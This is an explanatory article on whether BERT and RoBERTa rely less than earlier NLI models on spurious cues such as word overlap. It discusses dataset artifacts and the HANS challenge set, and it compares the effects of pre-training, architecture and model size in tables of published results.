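# Are BERT-style language models more robust to spurious correlations in natural language inference than earlier models?

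## What is a spurious correlation in natural language inference, and which models are being compared?

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates in meaning to another, the premise. A system picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is true, contradiction if it is false whenever the premise is true, and neutral otherwise. The correct label is the one an ordinary reader with ordinary knowledge of the world would choose, which is a looser standard than formal logic. Researchers adopted NLI as a test of language understanding because they assumed that a system could hardly do it well without working out what both sentences mean.

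By 2018 that assumption was in doubt. Several groups found that models could score highly by using spurious correlations, which are links between a feature of the input and the label that hold in the training data but are not valid reasons for the label. A decision rule based on such a link, such as "shared words mean entailment", is a heuristic. In the same year Google released BERT, a model trained on billions of words of ordinary text before any NLI examples, and it beat the older NLI models by a wide margin. Most of the experiments testing whether BERT and its successors rely less on heuristics than those older models date from 2018 to 2022.

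### How the cues got into the data

Two datasets supplied the training examples for most of the models in this debate. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the caption of a photo without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions included an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

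- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

About 2,500 workers took part. Workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption, so the three labels were almost equally common. For a tenth of the pairs, four other workers chose a label without seeing the writer's. At least three of the five people agreed on 98% of these pairs, so the labels are mostly sound.

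Captions describe simple visible scenes, so they leave out a good deal of language. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used the same procedure but took its premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. The resulting Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) has 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so the test material has a "matched" part from those five and a "mismatched" part from the other five. Both datasets are still in use. *Lost in Inference* (2024) used them to evaluate large language models.

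The weak point is that workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a required label, and someone who does this for hours, caption after caption, will settle into a routine. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reconstructed some of these routines from the finished text. To get an entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one (a dog became an animal, a guitar an instrument) or dropped words from the premise. To get a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause. To get a contradiction, they negated something or wrote that the person was sleeping, which contradicts nearly any activity. The word "cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

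Part of this may come from the instructions. Their example uses the words "animals" and "outdoors", leaves out the number of dogs, and adds "to catch a stick" to make its neutral sentence. The same patterns appear across the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the example primed the writers, which is plausible, but they inferred this from the finished sentences and did not repeat the collection with a different example.

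Having experts write the examples helps somewhat. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, has one test set written by lay writers and another by experts. The three words most typical of contradiction were all negations in the lay set, compared with only one of the top three in the expert set. But in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) still found the familiar pattern in clinical NLI pairs written by physicians, with explicit negation in the contradictions and generic versions of the premise's terms in the entailments. The physicians also wrote contradictions by declaring the patient healthy.

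### Two families of cue

The cues fall into two families that call for different tests.

Word overlap is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. In an invented example, the premise is "The nurse thanked the driver after the storm." The hypotheses "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse" both have 100% overlap, but the premise entails only the first. A model with the heuristic "full overlap means entailment" gets the first right and the second wrong.

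In the other family, the cue is in the hypothesis alone, usually as a single word. For the invented premise "A boy kicks a ball across the yard", the hypothesis "The boy is not moving" is a contradiction, and a model could label it correctly from the word "not" without looking at the premise. This shortcut fails on "The boy is not asleep", which the premise entails. Length can also be a cue. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words and punctuation marks are neutral, while a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments. Without seeing the premises, a classifier labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

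They ranked the giveaway words by pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of association:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is zero when the word and the label occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, and it rises as the word becomes more typical of that label. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" have high values for contradiction. None of the top words is very frequent, so a model that exploits these cues has to learn many of them.

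The cues vary widely in reliability. Among SNLI's entailed hypotheses, 8.8% consist entirely of words from the premise, against 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. Because the three labels are equally common, about 96% of fully overlapping pairs are entailments. The word "not" is a much weaker cue for contradiction. Bowman, Gauthier and colleagues (2016) found in *A Fast Unified Model for Parsing and Sentence Understanding* that only 45% of SNLI test pairs with "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis but not in the premise were contradictions, compared with about a third of all pairs.

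The individual pairs can still be labeled correctly, since "There are animals outdoors" does follow from the sentence about the dogs, but the training data contains too few counterexamples, which are pairs whose label goes against the heuristic.

### Why a high score can hide a heuristic

The usual measure of an NLI model is its in-distribution accuracy, the share of held-out pairs it labels correctly. These pairs came from the same workers under the same instructions as the training data, so they have the same skew. A heuristic that worked in training also works on the test, and the score can't distinguish a model that uses the heuristic from one that infers how the two sentences are related.

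McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training set that support the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. A model that got all 261 wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy over the full training set. Because training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, these pairs put little pressure on it to move away from the heuristic. In addition, 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis (as in "I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could handle them with a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

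Suppose a test has 100 sentence pairs with full word overlap, of which 90 are entailments and 10 are not, which is close to the proportion in MNLI. One model follows the heuristic and always answers "entailment". The other compares the sentences' meanings and gets one pair in ten wrong, among entailments and non-entailments alike.

| Invented model | All 100 pairs | The 90 that fit the heuristic | The 10 that break it |
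|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the heuristic | 90 correct | 90 correct | 0 correct |
| Compares meanings | 90 correct | 81 correct | 9 correct |

The two models get the same score on the whole set. If the second made slightly more mistakes, its overall score would be lower than the first's. The difference between them is visible only on the ten counterexamples, and ten pairs are easy to miss in an ordinary test set.

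A challenge set makes such pairs numerous. It is a test set built so that a given heuristic gives wrong answers on a known part of it. The best-known one for word overlap is HANS, which McCoy and colleagues generated from sentence templates: 30,000 pairs, all with full overlap, half of them entailments and half not. The model that follows the heuristic would score 50% there and the one that compares meanings 90%. The half that fits the heuristic is needed as well, because without it a model that never answered "entailment" would look perfect. (On the half that breaks the heuristic, BERT and the three earlier models that McCoy and colleagues tested all did badly.)

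There is an easier way to test whether a model relies on cues in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only classifier over the existing test sets and called the pairs it got right "easy" and the rest "hard". A model that owes its score to those cues should do much worse on the hard pairs. This method keeps the natural sentences that people wrote but gives less control, since a hard pair may be difficult for reasons unrelated to the cue.

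### The earlier models

Three models from 2016 represent the older generation, and each processes sentences differently. All three start from GloVe vectors, which assign each word a list of 300 numbers, computed in advance from large amounts of text. A word has the same vector in every sentence.

Decomposable Attention, which Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) presented in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, ignores word order altogether. It works in steps:

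1. For each premise word aᵢ and each hypothesis word bⱼ it computes a matching score, eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ), where F is a small neural network.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the words of the other sentence. Each word thus gets a blend of its closest counterparts.
3. A second network compares each word with its blend and produces a vector.
4. The model adds up these vectors for each sentence, and a final network turns the two sums into a label.

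Since a matching score depends only on the two words, and a sum is the same in any order, shuffling a sentence leaves the output unchanged. No amount of training would therefore let this model distinguish "The nurse thanked the driver" from "The driver thanked the nurse." Parikh and colleagues list a real failure in which the premise describes horses pulling a carriage that holds people and a dog, and the hypothesis is "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog." Their optional variant, which includes a small amount of order information, also fails on that pair.

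ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) does have access to word order. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, built it around a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. ESIM does this in both directions, so each word's vector reflects the words on either side. It then matches the two sentences much as Decomposable Attention does, takes differences and products of the matched vectors, and runs a second recurrent network over the result.

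SPINN, from the 2016 paper by Bowman, Gauthier and colleagues, builds a single vector for each sentence by following its parse tree, a diagram of which words belong together. For "the cat sat down", it combines the vectors for "the" and "cat", then those for "sat" and "down", and then those for the two phrases. SPINN encodes the two sentences separately, and a classifier then compares their vectors. The version in the HANS experiments takes a ready-made parse as input.

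On SNLI, Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, reached 86.3%, compared with 88.0% for ESIM and 83.2% for the best single version of SPINN. When Chen and colleagues replaced ESIM's first recurrent network with one that treats each word separately, accuracy fell 1.7 points to 86.3%. SPINN's lower score is harder to interpret because SPINN also lacks the word-by-word matching that the other two models use. Still, a model can come within two points of ESIM, a strong sequential model, without using word order, so SNLI does little to make any model use it.

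### BERT and RoBERTa

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a transformer, a network that relies on attention instead of recurrence. It takes the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, with a separator between them. Each layer recomputes every word's vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the words in the sequence, so from the first layer on, the vector of a word in the hypothesis can include information from the premise. Position markers preserve word order. BERT-base has 12 layers and BERT-large has 24.

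BERT-style models are first pre-trained on unlabelled text, then fine-tuned on labelled examples. BERT's pre-training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. In one pre-training task, 15% of the words or word pieces are selected, most of these are hidden, and the model learns to predict the originals from the context on both sides. In the other, it learns to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source, which is true half the time. To fine-tune the model for NLI, researchers add a small output layer for the three labels and continue training all the network's weights on labelled pairs. BERT-base reached 84.6% accuracy on the matched part of MNLI and BERT-large reached 86.7%, compared with the 72.3% that Williams and colleagues had measured for ESIM.

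BERT-style models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, are transformer encoders that are pre-trained on text and then fine-tuned on the task. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained on about 160 gigabytes of text rather than 16, according to *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020).

| Model | Treatment of the sentence pair | What comes from unlabelled text | Parameters |
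|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | Matches words, ignores order | Word vectors | 0.38 million |
| ESIM | Recurrent network, then matching | Word vectors | 4.3 million |
| SPINN | One vector per sentence, built along a parse tree | Word vectors | 3.7 million |
| BERT-base | Attention over both sentences together | Whole network, 16 GB of text | 110 million |
| RoBERTa | As BERT | Whole network, about 160 GB of text | Same architecture as BERT |

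### What the comparison mixes together

BERT and ESIM differ in at least their architecture, amount of training text, and size, so if BERT does better on a challenge set, that result alone doesn't show which difference is responsible. BERT-base has about 25 times as many parameters as ESIM. This ratio slightly overstates the gap because the usual counts for the older models leave out word vectors, but BERT's own word vectors (30,000 entries of 768 numbers) account for only about 23 million of its 110 million parameters.

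The older models also have some pre-training, since their GloVe vectors carry over knowledge from unlabelled text about which words resemble each other. But they have to learn how words combine into sentences from the NLI pairs alone, and a model that uses the overlap heuristic can do without that knowledge. Separating the factors requires models that differ in only one respect. For example, Tu and colleagues also trained the BERT-base architecture on MNLI from random weights, without pre-training.

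"More robust" also has several meanings, which can lead to opposite conclusions. The simplest is higher accuracy on the challenge set, which Tu and colleagues call robust accuracy. Another is a smaller drop from in-distribution accuracy to challenge-set accuracy. If an older model scores 72% on MNLI and 50% on a challenge set, and a newer one scores 85% and 60%, the newer model has the higher challenge score but also the larger drop, 25 points against 22. Drops from MNLI to HANS are harder to interpret because MNLI has three labels and HANS has only two, so random guessing yields about 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS.

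A third meaning is that the model relies less on the cue, which an overall score can hide completely. Two models might both score 60% on a balanced challenge set, but one gets 100% on the pairs that fit the heuristic and 20% on those that break it, while the other gets 60% on each. The first relies heavily on the cue, while the second shows no sign of using it. A model that guesses at random shows no sign of using it either, so lower reliance on a cue is useful only if the model also labels ordinary pairs well.

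## How did BERT compare with earlier models on the first test of word-overlap heuristics?

Researchers had tested earlier models for reliance on word overlap before anyone tested BERT. In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) paired comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" either with themselves, which is an entailment, or with a version that swaps the two people, which is a contradiction. InferSent, a recurrent model trained on SNLI, labelled most of the pairs as entailments and got 50.4% right. A model that only averages word vectors, and so can't tell the two versions apart, got 50.0%.

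McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, tested another construction. "The Knights believed the story was awful" contains the words "The Knights believed the story" but doesn't entail them. They gave 88 pairs of this kind to five recurrent models, which scored between 3% and 24%. Most of the correct answers were on pairs with a negation in the premise, and when McCoy and Linzen removed the negation words, no model scored above 3%. One of the five had first been trained to predict words in ordinary text, which is similar to BERT's pre-training but on a much smaller scale, and it scored 6%.

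In 2019 McCoy and colleagues expanded this pilot into HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) and tested BERT on it alongside Decomposable Attention, ESIM and SPINN.

### Three nested heuristics

HANS targets three versions of the idea that shared words mean entailment. Each one gives a wrong answer on the example beside it.

| Heuristic | A premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) |
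|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Every complete phrase in the premise is an unbroken run of words, and every unbroken run is made up of the premise's own words. The constituent heuristic is therefore a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic fails on all three examples in the table, while one that follows only the constituent heuristic fails on just the last. To keep the cases separate, McCoy and colleagues excluded unbroken runs from the lexical overlap part of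 HANS and complete phrases from the subsequence part.

McCoy et al. expected each heuristic to suit a different kind of model. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so they expected it to rely on lexical overlap. The recurrent ESIM might rely instead on runs of adjacent words shared by the two sentences, and the tree-based SPINN on complete shared phrases.

MNLI has few examples that would discourage a model from using these heuristics. Its training set has 1,274 pairs that support the subsequence heuristic and 72 that contradict it. For the constituent heuristic, the counts are 1,004 and 58. The subsequence counts include the constituent counts, so only 14 (72 minus 58) of the 392,702 training pairs contradict the subsequence heuristic in the way HANS tests it, with a hypothesis that isn't a complete phrase.

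### Templates and scoring

For each heuristic McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A template is a sentence pattern with slots. One of them turns "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" into the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". Filling the slots with different words gave 1,000 pairs per template, which makes 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all. (Most of the thirty templates come in a few variants, for instance with a phrase attached to the subject or to the object.)

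McCoy and colleagues took two precautions that matter for interpreting the scores. Nearly all the nouns can sensibly be the subject or object of the verbs, so HANS has no pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", which a model could solve using the fact that books don't read. For templates that depend on a verb that can take either a noun or a whole clause, such as "believed", they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each of the constructions involved, so a model's failure can't be explained by a lack of training examples of the construction.

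All four models were trained on MNLI and kept its three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction). HANS has only two, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart for its sentences. For example, if "The judge helped the actor" is true, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but most readers would take the sentence to imply that he didn't, which suggests contradiction. The researchers took each model's highest-scoring label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the two labels' scores instead made little difference, because the models almost always put more than half of the probability on one label.

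### The scores

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the average of the six HANS columns, which equals overall accuracy because each column covers 5,000 pairs.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
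| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

BERT's average is (95 + 99 + 98 + 16 + 4 + 16) / 6 = 54.7%, and ESIM's is (98 + 100 + 99 + 1 + 2 + 1) / 6 = 50.2%. Both are close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but always answering "entailment" would also average 50%, with 100% in three columns and 0% in the other three. ESIM's scores are very close to that pattern. BERT averaged about 97% on the entailed pairs and 12% on the rest, so it recognised roughly 1,800 of the 15,000 non-entailments, compared with the 7,500 or so expected from random guessing.

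Every model failed on all three heuristics, although the researchers had expected different heuristics to affect different kinds of model. Decomposable Attention can't distinguish the three heuristics, so it couldn't have failed on only some of them. ESIM can in principle distinguish them, but its scores are no better.

SPINN did best on the non-entailed subsequence pairs, with 6% against BERT's 4%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that its tree input helped because the misleading run of words ("the actor danced" in "The doctor near the actor danced") doesn't form a unit in the tree, whereas a model that reads from left to right processes it as one continuous stretch. This is a reasonable guess, but the lead is small, and SPINN also got more of the entailed subsequence pairs wrong. Averaged over the two halves, BERT scored 51.5% on subsequences and the other three models scored 51%. SPINN's loss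 on the entailed pairs offset its gain on the non-entailed ones, as would happen if it simply predicted "non-entailment" slightly more often.

### Where BERT's correct answers came from

BERT's 12% is spread very unevenly across the fifteen patterns that break a heuristic. The example sentences below are invented but follow the HANS templates. DA stands for Decomposable Attention, and the scores are percentages.

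| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap** | | | | | |
| The nurse thanked the driver. | The driver thanked the nurse. | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The nurse behind the driver saw the pilots. | The pilots saw the driver. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| The nurses called the driver who the pilots saw. | The driver called the pilots. | 4 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
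| The nurses saw the drivers and the pilots. | The drivers saw the pilots. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 39 |
| The nurses were helped by the drivers. | The nurses helped the drivers. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Subsequence** | | | | | |
| The nurse heard the driver resigned. | The nurse heard the driver. | 4 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| The nurse near the driver shouted. | The driver shouted. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| The nurse that thanked the driver saw the pilot. | The driver saw the pilot. | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
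| The nurses paid in the office danced. | The nurses paid in the office. | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Before the nurses moved the drivers arrived. | The nurses moved the drivers. | 2 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| **Constituent** | | | | | |
| Unless the nurses ran, the driver called the pilot. | The nurses ran. | 14 | 2 | 29 | 50 |
| Unless the nurses ran, the driver called the pilot. | The driver called the pilot. | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
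| The nurses said that the driver left. | The driver left. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| The nurses resigned, or the driver left. | The driver left. | 1 | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| Probably the nurses saw the driver. | The nurses saw the driver. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

About 85% of BERT's correct answers come from five patterns, and it scores 10% or less on the other ten. BERT and SPINN each outscore the other on seven patterns, and both score zero on passives. BERT's average is higher because its leads are mostly much larger.

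The most damaging result for BERT is in the first row, where it labelled every pair with the subject and object swapped as an entailment. This swap is about the simplest way to change a sentence's meaning without changing its words. Although BERT has access to word order, it did no better than Decomposable Attention on this pattern.

The 39% on conjunctions somewhat overstates how well BERT handles them. HANS also has conjunction pairs that are entailments, such as "The nurses saw the drivers and the pilots" with "The nurses saw the pilots". BERT got only 77% of those right, its lowest score on any entailed pattern, while each of the other three models got 100%. So it labeled 39% of the non-entailed conjunction pairs "non-entailment", along with 23% of the entailed ones. BERT does distinguish the two to some extent, but part of the 39% comes from a general tendency to label conjunction pairs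 "non-entailment".

This problem doesn't arise with clauses under words like "unless" and "if". BERT got half of these right, as well as all the corresponding entailments, where the premise begins with a word like "because" and the clause does follow. It had apparently learned something about what the individual words imply. It didn't extend this to the rest of the sentence, since it always treated the main clause next to the "unless" clause as a fact. Decomposable Attention got 14% of the clauses under words like "unless" and "if" right, which shows that a model can get some of these pairs without any grammar, because a word such as "unless" in the premise is itself a clue.

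### How firm the ranking is

McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with neutral and contradiction already merged in the training data. They describe the results as similar, and all four models again labeled nearly everything as entailment. But SPINN now slightly outscored BERT on the non-entailed pairs, averaging 10% to BERT's 9%. BERT scored 4% for lexical overlap, 2% for subsequence and 20% for constituents, while SPINN scored 6%, 14% and 11%. BERT stayed slightly ahead across entailed and non-entailed pairs together (54% to 52%) because SPINN again made more mistakes on the entailed pairs. BERT also lost most of its advantage on lexical overlap, which McCoy and colleagues had singled out as a sign that it makes more use of word order.

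He, Zha and Wang (2019) independently got similar results in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, where they trained BERT, ESIM and Decomposable Attention on MNLI as baselines for a debiasing method. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of non-entailments a model finds with the share of its "non-entailment" answers that are correct.

| F1 on non-entailed pairs (out of 100) | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
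|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| ESIM | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| BERT | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |

F1 can't be compared directly with accuracy, but scores this low mean that the models, including BERT, found only a few percent of the non-entailments. As in the original experiment, BERT led on lexical overlap and constituents but not on subsequences, where ESIM scored higher.

McCoy and colleagues tested their MNLI-trained BERT on the older comparison sentences from Dasgupta and colleagues, in which both sentences of a pair use the same words. It got all the entailments right, but only 28% of the short non-entailments and 26% of the long ones. This is a milder form of the lopsided pattern BERT showed on HANS.

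Small differences between these figures deserve little weight, because *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) later reported accuracies from 0% to 66% on the subject-object swap across 100 fine-tuning runs of BERT. Some later overall scores for BERT are also higher. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) reported 62.4% for BERT with ordinary training and 50.6% for an older type of attention model.

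### The human baseline

Some HANS sentences are awkward to read, and a model's errors would mean little if people made them too, so McCoy and colleagues collected human judgments. They divided HANS into 114 finer categories, took 20 pairs from each, and had five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge every pair. Each worker also judged ten very easy control pairs, and the researchers excluded the 105 of 200 workers who missed any of them. The remaining 95 averaged 76% accuracy. Three linguists who hadn't heard of the project each judged one pair per category and averaged 97%.

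McCoy and colleagues conclude that HANS is harder for people than MNLI, because people scored 76% on HANS, while crowd workers scored 92% on MNLI in Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). HANS probably is harder, but the two scores were calculated differently. The HANS score is an average over individuals. Nangia and Bowman trained their workers on 20 examples with answers, then took the majority vote of five people on each pair, which cancels out many individual mistakes. Their workers also came from a different platform, Hybrid, although McCoy and colleagues describe the two groups as the same population.

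Several of the subsequence templates produce sentences of a kind that people also misread. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some wrongly answered afterwards that Jerry had played the violin.

Crowd workers got 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments right, while BERT got 97% and 12%. If the workers had relied on shared words, they too would have done very well on the entailments and badly on the non-entailments. Their mistakes look more like inattention or confusion, which affects both kinds of pair. The control questions are unlikely to have produced this balance by screening out workers who used the heuristic. Half of the controls repeated the premise word for word, and the other half added a "not" that wasn't in the premise, so a worker who went by shared words alone would have passed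 them all.

On the non-entailed pairs, untrained crowd workers were right about six times as often as BERT, so the difficulty of HANS can't explain the models' low scores.

### Training data, architecture or pre-training?

McCoy and colleagues put much of the blame on MNLI. Other work had shown that the version of BERT they used does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They think it unlikely that BERT lost this ability when it was fine-tuned on MNLI, which is much smaller than its pretraining data. They suggest instead that BERT could identify who did what to whom but hadn't learned from MNLI that this matters for entailment. When the researchers added HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT, ESIM and, with small exceptions, SPINN scored close to 100%, which fits this explanation.

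They also argue that MNLI must contain at least some information that counters the heuristics, because SPINN did better than ESIM and Decomposable Attention after training on the same pairs. The evidence for this is weaker, since SPINN's averages over all of HANS, 51% in the main experiment and 52% with merged labels, are barely above the 50% of the other two.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that BERT differs from the other three models in both pre-training and architecture. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may have done better because it had seen more text rather than because of its design. Tu and colleagues later attributed the advantage of pre-trained models to better use of the few counterexamples in the training data, but the 2019 experiment could not test such explanations.

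This result alone supports only a modest claim about robustness. In the main experiment, BERT recognised 12% of the non-entailments, the pairs where the heuristics fail, compared with 6% for the best earlier model, but it was still wrong on almost nine out of ten.

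## Does the advantage come from pre-training, architecture or size?

Tu and colleagues compared BERT-base trained from random weights with pre-trained BERT and RoBERTa models, each in two sizes, to separate some of the factors that the 2019 comparison had mixed together.

Each model went through the MNLI training data for 20 epochs. Tu and colleagues kept the version with the highest accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs and averaged the results of five runs. They took the ESIM scores from the 2019 paper by He, Zha and Wang. All figures are percentages.

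| Model | Pre-training text | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from random weights | None | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| ESIM | Word vectors only | 78.1 | 49.1 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 |

### The same network with and without pre-training

Without pre-training, BERT-base did no better on HANS than ESIM, but pre-training raised its score by almost 13 points. The transformer architecture therefore does not improve robustness by itself, at least when the model is trained only on MNLI.

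One weakness of the comparison is that the model with random weights also does poorly on ordinary NLI. It scores 67.9% on MNLI, ten points below ESIM and almost 17 below the pre-trained version. A model that gets a third of the ordinary pairs wrong may not have learned enough grammar to do well on HANS, whatever heuristics it uses. The training settings may also have lowered its scores, because Tu and colleagues used the same low learning rate for all their models, and that rate suits fine-tuning better than training from random weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a transformer would do on HANS if it reached 84% on MNLI without pre-training.

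The amount of text can't be the whole explanation either. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* that BERT's pre-training text has roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the GloVe word vectors come from about 840 billion. Earlier models that start from GloVe therefore draw on far more text than BERT, but only for their word vectors.

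Testing a recurrent network with the same kind of pre-training would show whether the transformer matters. The obvious candidate is ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. *Symmetric Regularization based BERT for Pair-wise Semantic Reasoning* (2019) lists an ELMo-based model at 76.4% on the matched part of MNLI, but its HANS results cover only BERT models. McCoy and colleagues didn't include a pre-trained recurrent model either, and ELMo doesn't seem to have a published HANS score. The closest substitute, a pre-trained recurrent model in McCoy and Linzen's 2018 pilot, also failed, but it had far less pre-training than BERT. So pre-training made the difference for a transformer, but it is still an open question whether it would for a recurrent network.

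### More text

RoBERTa-base, which was pre-trained on ten times as much text as BERT-base, scored 11.6 points higher on HANS. It also scored higher than BERT-large, which has almost three times as many parameters.

In Tu and colleagues' figures, the extra text helped almost evenly across the parts of HANS, although they write that it helped mainly on the lexical overlap part.

| HANS accuracy | Lexical overlap | Constituent | Subsequence |
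|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.8 | 59.1 | 52.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 88.5 | 70.0 | 63.9 |
| Gain | 12.7 | 10.9 | 11.2 |

Both models find lexical overlap much the easiest of the three. On subsequences, BERT-base is still close to 50%, even after this long fine-tuning.

The gain may not come from the amount of text alone. Hendrycks and colleagues call the amount of data one of the largest differences between BERT and RoBERTa, but the models differ in other ways too. For example, RoBERTa's pre-training leaves out BERT's task of predicting whether one passage follows another. No experiment in this group varies only the amount of pre-training text and then tests the result on HANS.

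### Larger and smaller models

Tu and colleagues found that going from base to large added 8.9 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa. In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) tested four smaller pre-trained BERTs, the smallest of which has 4.4 million parameters, about as many as ESIM. They also tested ALBERT, a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. They fine-tuned every model with two training programs, a widely used one from the company Hugging Face and their own.

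| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI, Hugging Face | HANS, Hugging Face | MNLI, own program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 72.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 76.5 | 50.4 | 78.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
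| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 87.5 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 84.2 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 85.5 | 70.5 |

The four small BERTs were all pre-trained, but none got above 52.3% on HANS, so pre-training alone is not sufficient. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) found the same for a tiny pre-trained BERT. That model labelled all of the entailed subsequence pairs correctly but none of the non-entailed ones, so it behaved almost exactly like ESIM.

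These small models also make it possible to compare models with similar MNLI accuracy, which helps address the weakness in Tu and colleagues' comparison. With Bhargava and colleagues' own program, BERT-small reached 78.4% on MNLI, close to ESIM's 78.1%, and 51.1% on HANS, against ESIM's 49.1%. BERT-tiny and the randomly initialised BERT-base scored about the same on both tests. Among models with similar MNLI accuracy, then, pre-training raised HANS accuracy by at most a point or two. Only models that scored above 83% on MNLI showed clear gains on HANS, and no model without pre-training scored that high.

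The table also shows that robustness does not simply follow from doing well on MNLI. With the Hugging Face program, BERT-base and ALBERT-base score within a point of each other on MNLI but almost 13 points apart on HANS.

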